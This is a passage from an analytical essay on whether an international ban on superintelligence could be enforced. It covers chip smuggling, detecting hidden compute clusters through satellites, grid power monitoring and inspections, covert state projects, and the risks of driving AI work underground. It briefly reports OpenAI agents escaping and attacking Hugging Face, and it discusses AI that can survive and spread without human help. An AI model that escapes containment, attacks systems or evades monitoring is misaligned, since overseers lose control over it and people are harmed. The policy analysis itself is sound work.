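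Smuggling and substitution are large relative to China's own supply but small relative to American computing power, and the two sides mostly disagree about which comparison matters. For a ban on superintelligence, the size of the largest single project matters more than either.

### How a real ban would differ

Export controls restrict China's access to chips but leave AI itself legal there. They have created an illegal market in chips and moved some computing abroad. But Moonshot and DeepSeek develop their models openly, raise money from investors and sell to the public, so there has been no test of whether anyone could run a frontier laboratory in hiding. A ban that China enforced would remove much of the demand for smuggled chips, because buyers could no longer profit from them openly.

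China's government also opposes the controls. Selling restricted chips is not a crime there, which is why dealers could advertise them online. American enforcement has also been limited. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The H200s that Beijing's refusal left in Hong Kong give some idea of what its cooperation could achieve. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100, so these chips have nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But companies waiting for a permit are easier to stop than smugglers.

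In other respects the controls were easier to enforce than a ban would be. Chinese companies could buy weaker chips legally, rent better ones abroad or use domestic ones, which all reduced the demand for smuggled chips. A ban on frontier AI would try to close all these routes. The tripling of smuggling in 2025 suggests that some buyers would turn to the illegal market when a legal route closed, at least while they could still use the chips profitably.

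In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes what a ban would need in addition to export controls. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who helped found Mechanize.) Governments would prohibit large training runs at home, gather all sizeable groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let other countries verify this. They would also restrict research that made small groups of chips more useful. He thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding old ones, because only a few factories make AI chips.

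Smuggling today would make such a ban harder to enforce later, because smuggled chips may have no reliable sales records that inspectors could use to find them. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips, and those with chips at secret military sites might refuse to let anyone count them.

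## Whether a hidden AI project could reach the frontier

Smuggled chips would undermine a ban only if somebody could gather enough of them to build what the ban forbids. Algorithmic progress lowers the number needed each year. Since late 2025, several researchers have estimated how large a covert project could grow before the authorities enforcing a ban found it, and how long it would need to catch up to the frontier. Most of these estimates start from the same draft treaty.

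### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin. It is also below the training compute of models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Other proposals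 are looser, such as that of Andrea Miotti and his coauthors, who would put the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Governments would track chips and check that data centres were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. People could keep using today's AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

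The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate, until home computers become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that no chip limit would catch it. Governments would enforce the research limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

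The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet want such a treaty and that a covert state project might succeed despite it. A country could also break the treaty openly. Since data centres would keep running, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with a million H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

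### How many chips could stay hidden

Enforcing such a treaty involves watching the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Governments could track new chips from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production, and they could cut the power to a monitored data centre. But inspectors cannot watch or switch off a data centre they don't know about.

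Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is a generous one because a single project would need every missing chip to reach it. However, investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

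Electricity use makes a large site harder to hide. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the rated power of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts. For 100,000 chips, that comes to

100,000 × 10.2 kW / 8 = 127,500 kW, or roughly 130 MW

About 106,000 American households use this much power. In practice the servers draw closer to 100 MW, but cooling brings the total to about 160 MW.

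Koopmanschap and Barten judged how well existing methods would find data centres of different sizes. They give ratings rather than percentages:

| H100-equivalents | Power used by servers | If nobody hides the site | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody could rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Nobody could rule it out |
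| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container and looks like nothing unusual | Little chance of detection |

The limit of 10,000 rests on a single test of a computer program that examined satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than a program that uses public images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, nobody had previously published a basic assessment of what such images can and cannot show.

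Parshall asked whether the American electricity grid could reveal much smaller sites. With cooling, the 16 chips that the treaty leaves unregistered use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. He supposed that someone had divided a forbidden training run among many sites of this size, and calculated how many random inspections would find at least one. If k out of N possible sites contain hidden chips, the chance that n inspections find one is

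1 − (1 − k/N)^n

A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 sites. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States where such a site might go unnoticed, so inspectors would need about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year for two years, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131. The last column in this table assumes the sites are chosen in the way that is worst for the inspectors.

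| Operations in the hidden run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these inspection numbers are manageable. The largest training runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP might escape detection, but that is now well short of the frontier.

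These results assume that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit and can trust the electricity data. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. His estimates therefore apply to a hidden private project in a country whose government wants to find it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* similarly concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Neither result is much evidence about whether a state programme could stay secret, since a government could falsify its own electricity records. A government can also keep tens of thousands of employees quiet for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

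Parshall's test for deterrence resembles the earlier calculation for a hidden laboratory, but without the costs. A rational evader goes ahead if

probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain is 19 times as large as the penalty, a 95% chance of detection is only just enough to deter a hidden project. A government that expected superintelligence to decide a war might think the gain was even larger.

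### How fast methods improve

How long a given number of chips stays harmless depends on how fast algorithms improve. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2–6 times a year, and most people writing about treaties use 3.

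Some other measures give similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the rate at 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running models that score equally well on difficult science questions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the growing length of tasks AI can complete, though it warns that part of the calculation rests on only two model families.

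Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. The savings ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Barnett's paper on the closing window for restraint gives a range of 3 to 60. The estimates differ partly because the lower one, from Ho and colleagues, covers only the first and largest stage of training, and developers have since greatly improved the later stages. Some small models also look efficient only because they learned from a larger model's answers.

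Small projects may benefit much less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements work best at large scale. Ho's estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over ten years, but for a training run of 10^16 operations the gain may have been as small as 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. At the scale of 2023 training runs, the switch to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale). Progress under a ban might therefore be slow for years and then jump suddenly, which would be much harder to prepare for than a steady threefold gain each year.

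### A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the earlier scenario "AI 2027", published "AI 2040: Plan A". The new scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research, so the covert project has about a 200th of the computing power that everyone else uses for AI research.

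If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the time needed to make up a gap of G is

t = ln G / ln a

The table applies this formula to the gap of 200, and to a gap of 2,000 in case superintelligence needs ten times as much computing as the legal developers had. The last column gives the time until 10,000 chips can do what once took 100,000. A dangerous project would then be small enough that satellites begin to miss it.

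| Yearly improvement in methods | Gap of 200 | Gap of 2,000 | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13.1 years | 18.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 6.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 0.6 years |

If progress continued at 3 times a year, the covert project could do after 4.8 years what developers with 200 times as many chips could do at the start. Parshall assumes that progress would slow to 1.5 times a year under a treaty like MIRI's, in which case it would take 13 years.

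A covert project this large would be very hard to hide. It would have six times the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and if it used H100s, its servers would be rated at about 640 MW. It would have about as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in total by the end of 2025, but those are spread among many buyers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1% would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most of it probably in universities and small companies.

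On the other hand, a gap of 200 overstates how far the covert project is behind any single rival, because the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research belong to many developers. The largest data centre today has about 1.2 million, which is 12 times as many as a hidden cluster of 100,000. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, they would close that gap in 2.3 years, and at 1.5 times a year it would take about six. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could also complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. The largest known runs have probably used more, but a well-equipped covert project could probably still match a recent model without new discoveries. It is much less clear that it could go on to reach superintelligence.

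A covert project could also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Developers today have little reason to spend more than about four and a half months on one run, because chips, methods and budgets improve so quickly that a rival who started later would overtake them. On Parshall's assumptions about a ban, this limit rises to about two years. Training for 5.4 times as long would reduce the gap from a factor of 200 to a factor of 37, which would take about nine years to close at a rate of 1.5 times a year. But researchers also need chips for the many experiments they run before a large training run, and longer training would not help with those.

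Readers have questioned how long the scenario's covert project would take. In the version where countries race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, while the covert project takes until about 2044. One critic asked why a project with access to published research would need more than ten years to do what open developers could finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project has very little. That answer is persuasive only if methods improve slowly. Another critic doubted that government oversight could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. At half the usual rate, the gap would close in just under ten years.

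The same critic thought covert projects were less of a threat than "Plan A" suggests. He put the chance of spies uncovering one at over 70%, and thought that chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. He also expected that governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would not want to cheat. He would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A co-author of the scenario replied that this would make a hidden cluster more valuable. In "Plan A", legal developers keep advancing under supervision, so 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage. If everyone else stopped, a covert project could end up with the most capable AI in the world, even if the ban slowed it down.

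### How much research would continue

In an earlier paper, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop 36 improvements in training methods that went into two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He concluded that limits on computing alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

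Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that result and says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. But he adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale to find out which are worth using. Barnett also found that the computing needed for the more demanding innovations had been doubling every year. Researchers with a few chips could therefore produce many ideas but might not know which ones worked. How much this would hold them back is uncertain, because AI companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell how much a lack of computing limits the companies' research.

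The law would also discourage people who could easily break it. Most researchers would not risk prison, and investors would withdraw. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its level before the ban. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The estimate is roughly consistent with the decline in published psychedelic research, but no study of AI researchers supports it.

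Even if the estimate is right, progress might not fall in proportion to effort. If it did, a gap that takes 4.8 years to close today would take 48 years with 10% of the effort. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so a tenth as many might achieve much more than a tenth as much. If the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would give 32% of today's rate, and the gap would close in about 15 years. That rate is close to Parshall's assumption of 1.5 times a year. By the same rule, closing the gap with 1% of the effort would take 48 years.

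Leaks could speed up a covert project considerably. "Plan A" makes all AI research public, so that countries can check each other's work and companies have less reason to look for better methods. A covert project could then use those methods without having to develop them. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this advantage by having legal developers rely more on extra chips, which a covert project cannot copy. MIRI's treaty would leave much less new research to leak, but only by making much of that research a crime.

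AI systems that can do research could matter even more. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A shortage of skilled people willing to break the law would then hardly limit a covert project. A copied AI system is also harder to find than a human researcher, although governments could monitor AI systems closely without raising the same objections about privacy and rights. If automated researchers doubled the rate of progress under a ban, the 13 years in the table would become six and a half. These systems would still need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so they would help a covert project with 100,000 chips much more than one with a hundred.

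Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying research limits, many of them based on existing practice. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and AI companies could have them too. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no country has ever demanded one.

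### What would end governments' ability to enforce a ban

All these estimates describe conditions at one time. In his 2026 paper, Barnett asks which changes would make a ban impossible to enforce later, and how hard they would be to undo. His 15 possible changes fall into these groups:

| Difficulty of reversing | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; a new approach that needs little computing; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
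| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; better methods of training across many small sites; failure of research limits; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
| Possible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

He considers the creation of a dangerous model a turning point because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Training may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. The files of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control small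 clusters everywhere as well as look for large data centres.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful one. Such a model may be close, since OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks without help. Barnett says there is no clear point of no return, and that people may recognise one only after passing it. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never decide on a ban. None of his recommendations would stop AI development today.

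### How much doubt governments would accept

Scher, Barnett and their coauthors all work for MIRI, and Parshall tests MIRI's treaty. People who favour a halt have a reason to present it as workable and to say that time is running out. But some of their findings are inconvenient for them. Barnett's result about eight H100s is among the best evidence that a simple limit on computing would fail, and it forced MIRI to defend a much less popular ban on research. The AI Futures Project is also promoting its own plan.

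Others are more doubtful about the technology. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, which is based on about a week of work, concludes that current prototypes for checking that chips only run finished models would probably be ineffective. This problem applies to declared data centres as well as hidden ones. Barnett's fallback is for countries to switch off chips and let rivals confirm it, which would work but would give up the income from existing AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) supports verification, but says that no single method is foolproof and that countries may resent inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty. It recommends combining several methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

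Better technology might not settle the matter either. An article in War on the Rocks compares AI verification with the talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not seismologists' estimates. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by limiting large data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving out research and small clusters. Such a treaty would be easier to sign, but if methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips on the day of signing would need fewer than 500 five years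 later.

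## Whether hidden AI work would be more dangerous

A ban could end most AI development and still do harm if the people who continued were much more reckless. Kurzweil feared this in 2000, and in 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the case at greater length during an online debate about pausing AI.

### The case that a pause would backfire

Belrose expected any realistic pause to bind only some Western countries. Illegal laboratories would form inside those countries and train models remotely, on chips in places without a pause. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI while they had the chance, and their progress would set a deadline by which the pause had to end. Legal laboratories could test safety methods only on older and weaker models.

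In this account, only the illegal laboratories would be hidden, since the foreign companies would work openly under looser rules. Her point about safety research is also somewhat weaker now. When she wrote, the strongest model researchers could have studied during a pause was GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable, and a ban on training stronger ones would not stop anyone from experimenting on existing ones.

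Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting is still better if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. By the formula for Bostrom's simplest model, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about nine years, while a 20% risk falling at the same rate justifies only eight months. He deliberately leaves out future generations, who would have much more to lose from extinction than from a delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating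 AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's warnings about pauses don't depend on these figures. He thinks a pause could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. He also thinks a pause that exempted national security would move AI development from civilian companies to the military. He expects this to lead to more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of a coup and perhaps less competent safety work.

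Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are only a few months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which a developer would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the danger below a set limit, but its lead allows only 12. So this kind of pause, though the least likely to push work into hiding, may be too short to help.

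A supporter of a ban could answer that many of Bostrom's warnings describe bad laws, and that legislators should write better ones. This is a good answer to his warning about a military exemption, which legislators could leave out, but a weaker one to his warning about secret cheating, which no wording can prevent.

### What illegality would do to research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that some work would continue after a ban. In *Why a research ban?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that an underground network might form to share results, and that nobody can stop scientists from thinking. But they expect a ban on publishing new AI algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, as they would with somebody enriching uranium in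 a garage. They also think research would slow further if people widely believed it could kill everyone.

The 99.9% figure is a guess, and a great deal depends on it. If 20,000 people have the skills to advance the frontier and 0.1% of them carried on, there would be 20 left. Scher's guess that 1–10% of the effort would survive corresponds to 200–2,000 people. Twenty people scattered around the world would struggle to build anything new, but 2,000 could staff a large laboratory if they could find one another.

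Some people who want AI stopped would be glad to see it driven underground. They argue that the greatest danger comes from thousands of researchers freely building on each other's work. A hidden group that can't publish, sell services or raise money has to make every discovery itself.

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much having fewer teams, and isolating them from each other, could slow the work. Suppose that dangerous AI requires five more breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before, and that a team working alone takes 20 years on average to make each one. If 100 teams share their results, the median time to make all five is about a year. If only ten teams share, it is about nine years. If those ten work in isolation, the median time until one of them finishes is about 43 years.

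The advantage disappears if hidden teams can read the results of legal ones, as they could under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains the plan, one reader proposed criminal penalties for spreading new methods, citing Google's publication of the transformer as an example. A co-author replied that such a rule would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' claims about safety. Secrecy might therefore reduce the chance that dangerous AI is built, but increase the danger from any system that is.

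### How reckless hidden work would have to be

Let P be the chance that somebody reaches a dangerous level of AI within a given period, and H the chance of disaster if they do. Hidden work under a ban is more dangerous than open work without one if

P(hidden) × H(hidden) > P(open) × H(open)

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose open development has a 90% chance of reaching dangerous AI within 20 years and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does, for a total risk of 9%. Suppose also that hidden developers would have a 60% chance of causing a disaster if they reached dangerous AI. A ban would then leave the total risk unchanged if hidden developers had a 15% chance of reaching it, since 60% of 15% is 9%. If the ban reduced their chance to 5%, the risk would fall to 3%. If it left them a 30% chance, the risk would double to 18%.

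The table gives the break-even chance for other assumptions about open work, always with a 90% chance that open developers succeed.

| Chance of disaster from open work | Break-even if hidden work has a 60% chance of disaster | Break-even if hidden work is certain to cause disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% | 75% | 45% |

Someone who thinks open development is very dangerous has little reason to worry that hidden projects would be more reckless, because H can't exceed 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, no matter who builds it, so for them a ban helps if it lowers P at all. Belrose thought companies were already aligning their models fairly well. On her view, a careless hidden project could be dozens of times as dangerous as a legal one, and even a small chance of such a project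 would be a strong reason against a ban. Much of the argument about underground work is therefore about how dangerous legal work is.

Nobody has measured how much more reckless hidden developers would be. They would hurry to finish before inspectors found them, and they could not invite outside experts to test their models. They would also be willing to risk prison, and He Jiankui's forged ethics approval suggests that such people may be careless about other rules too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some people in the industry openly say that humanity should die and give way to AI, and a ban might deter these people least.

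On the other hand, a hidden laboratory would have few users to harm and no competitor releasing a new model every few months. It would also have a strong reason to keep its AI off the internet. When OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was embarrassed and delayed. The same accident at an illegal laboratory could have revealed it to the police. But hidden developers might not know how to contain their AI, even if they wanted to, and they would have less help with it.

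### Legal development is partly hidden too

AI companies use their strongest models internally before the public hears of them, so legal work is less open than this comparison assumes. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it appeared internally. He expected this delay to grow as companies came to fear a public backlash and faster competition.

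He predicted that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the first AI to match the best human experts at everything was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He expected companies to bring in the White House partly to protect themselves from whistleblowers, since a president who already supported the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies still discovered it.

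Kokotajlo once thought secrecy was safer because openness would speed up the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He now wants companies to report what their best internal models can do, publish their safety arguments and let thousands of outside researchers study the models, while keeping the model files secure. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

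Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, so legal development is less closed than he feared. A legal company also has to answer to courts, and its employees can complain about it without confessing to a crime. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a legal company. Belrose's argument is strongest against a ban that replaces a well-inspected industry with a secret one, but today's industry is only partly inspected.

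### Secret state projects and small illegal laboratories

A reckless hidden project may not be a capable one. A small illegal laboratory might take terrible risks, but it would have few chips, little money and no protection from the police. A government could pay for thousands of staff and let them share results, which would remove most of the benefits of isolation. "Plan A" estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal, and predicts that it would have trouble staying hidden, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

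These invented numbers show how the two kinds of project might compare:

| | Secret state project | Small illegal laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching dangerous AI | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance of disaster if it does | 30% | 90% |
| Risk | 6% | 0.45% |

On these numbers, about 14 independent illegal laboratories would together create as much risk as the state project. The terrorists Kurzweil warns about are therefore the less likely danger, unless they steal a finished model.

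A state has good reasons to keep control of its AI, and it could afford a serious safety programme. But its officials might punish anyone who reported a problem, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk shows that a secret state programme can be careless. Even if the system worked perfectly, a state might use it to coerce other countries or its own citizens. That danger would be greater if everyone else had obeyed the ban and had no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

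Limits on publication would do little to stop governments from using AI methods in secret. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories and jointly kept a very efficient new method secret. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it without telling the other. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups, but only inspections or a shared fear of the technology would restrain the two states.

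### When a pause ends

If a ban is temporary, developers may return to AI with better chips and unused ideas. Researchers call this an overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers might then make many years of progress in a few months, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes.

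Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) describes two simple possibilities for AI progress after a pause. Progress might catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or resume at the old speed from where it stopped. He expects something in between.

There is little historical evidence for a large jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally imposed pause followed by unusually fast growth. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts to break it in 1939, and there was little further progress until 1963, when engineers fitted cars with jet engines developed for aircraft. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite return to the pre-war trend. A follow-up discussion adds the US Navy between the world wars as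 a possible partial example, though the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and the rules on recombinant DNA were stricter after the 1974 pause than before it. Investors and skilled people move to other fields, and skilled people take longer than investors to return. Chips would also improve more slowly during a pause, because AI developers are among the main buyers.

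These are good reasons to doubt that a pause normally leads to a jump, but the search may have missed partial cases, such as the solar patent boom of the 1970s, which apparently drew in part on existing designs that had lacked buyers. AI might also be unusually prone to jumps, since a developer can often make a model more capable just by using more computing power, whereas engineers had to redesign a car around a jet engine.

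The danger depends on what accumulates during a ban. "Plan A" holds back software while computing power keeps growing. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), objects that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. "Plan A" estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a process that would once have taken a year might take less than a day.

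Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Plan A answers with what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also suggests that someone could design a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power, which would be easier to enforce. That would leave fewer chips waiting to be used, but ideas could still accumulate. MIRI's treaty tries to restrict both.

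A temporary ban also has to meet a harder test than a permanent one. Return to the invented numbers, and suppose that hidden developers have a 10% chance of reaching dangerous AI during the ban and a 60% chance of disaster if they do. That is a risk of 6%. If they fail, open development resumes with its usual 90% chance of success. The total risk stays below the original 9% only if

6% + 0.9 × 0.9 × H(after) < 9%

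The chance of disaster from open work after the ban, H(after), must therefore be below about 3.7%, down from 10%. Safety research during the ban could lower it that far, but a sudden jump afterwards would make that harder.

### Enforcement and state power

Even an effective ban could be not worth having if enforcing it required a dictatorship. Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, who later helped found Mechanize, thought that a ban could not last indefinitely without "a worldwide police state". He argued that computing has halved in price every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel out the increase within about a decade. As better algorithms lowered the cost of training further, police would eventually have to monitor home computers.

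Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts replied to both in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. He imagines telling somebody in 1978 that no nuclear plant started in the United States after that year would be finished before 2023. Regulators stopped the industry while ordinary life continued, without the war, economic collapse or Orwellian government that person might have expected. Heninger also doubts that research easily moves abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities that took decades to build up their skills and investors. Countries that flout international rules rarely attract skilled workers and investors. He thinks precedents of about 50 years make a century-long ban plausible, but offer much less guidance about a ban of a thousand years.

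Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that controls on AI need not be more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons if governments act soon, since few people keep dozens of advanced chips at home. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they add that people could keep using today's chatbots and medical AI could continue under supervision. Their ban would also bar governments from building superintelligence, so it would not hand the technology to the state.

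These replies are persuasive as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enforcement would become much more burdensome if dangerous AI needed only a consumer computer, which is why they want to stop research on algorithms as well as large training runs. But that part of the ban would intrude on researchers far more than chip inspections would, because it would restrict what they could publish and work on. The threat to liberty therefore depends on when the ban starts, since an early ban would impose those limits on a fairly small profession, while a late one might require surveillance of everybody.

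Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent by default, because there would be nowhere left to develop AI and show that it could be safe. Looser enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes, so negotiators would have to choose how much of each danger to accept.

The invented numbers can also include the risk of lasting tyranny. If a ban reduces the risk of an AI disaster from 9% to 3%, then for someone who considers tyranny and disaster equally bad, the ban is worth having as long as it adds less than a 6% chance of tyranny. Someone who considers tyranny half as bad as disaster could accept up to 12%.
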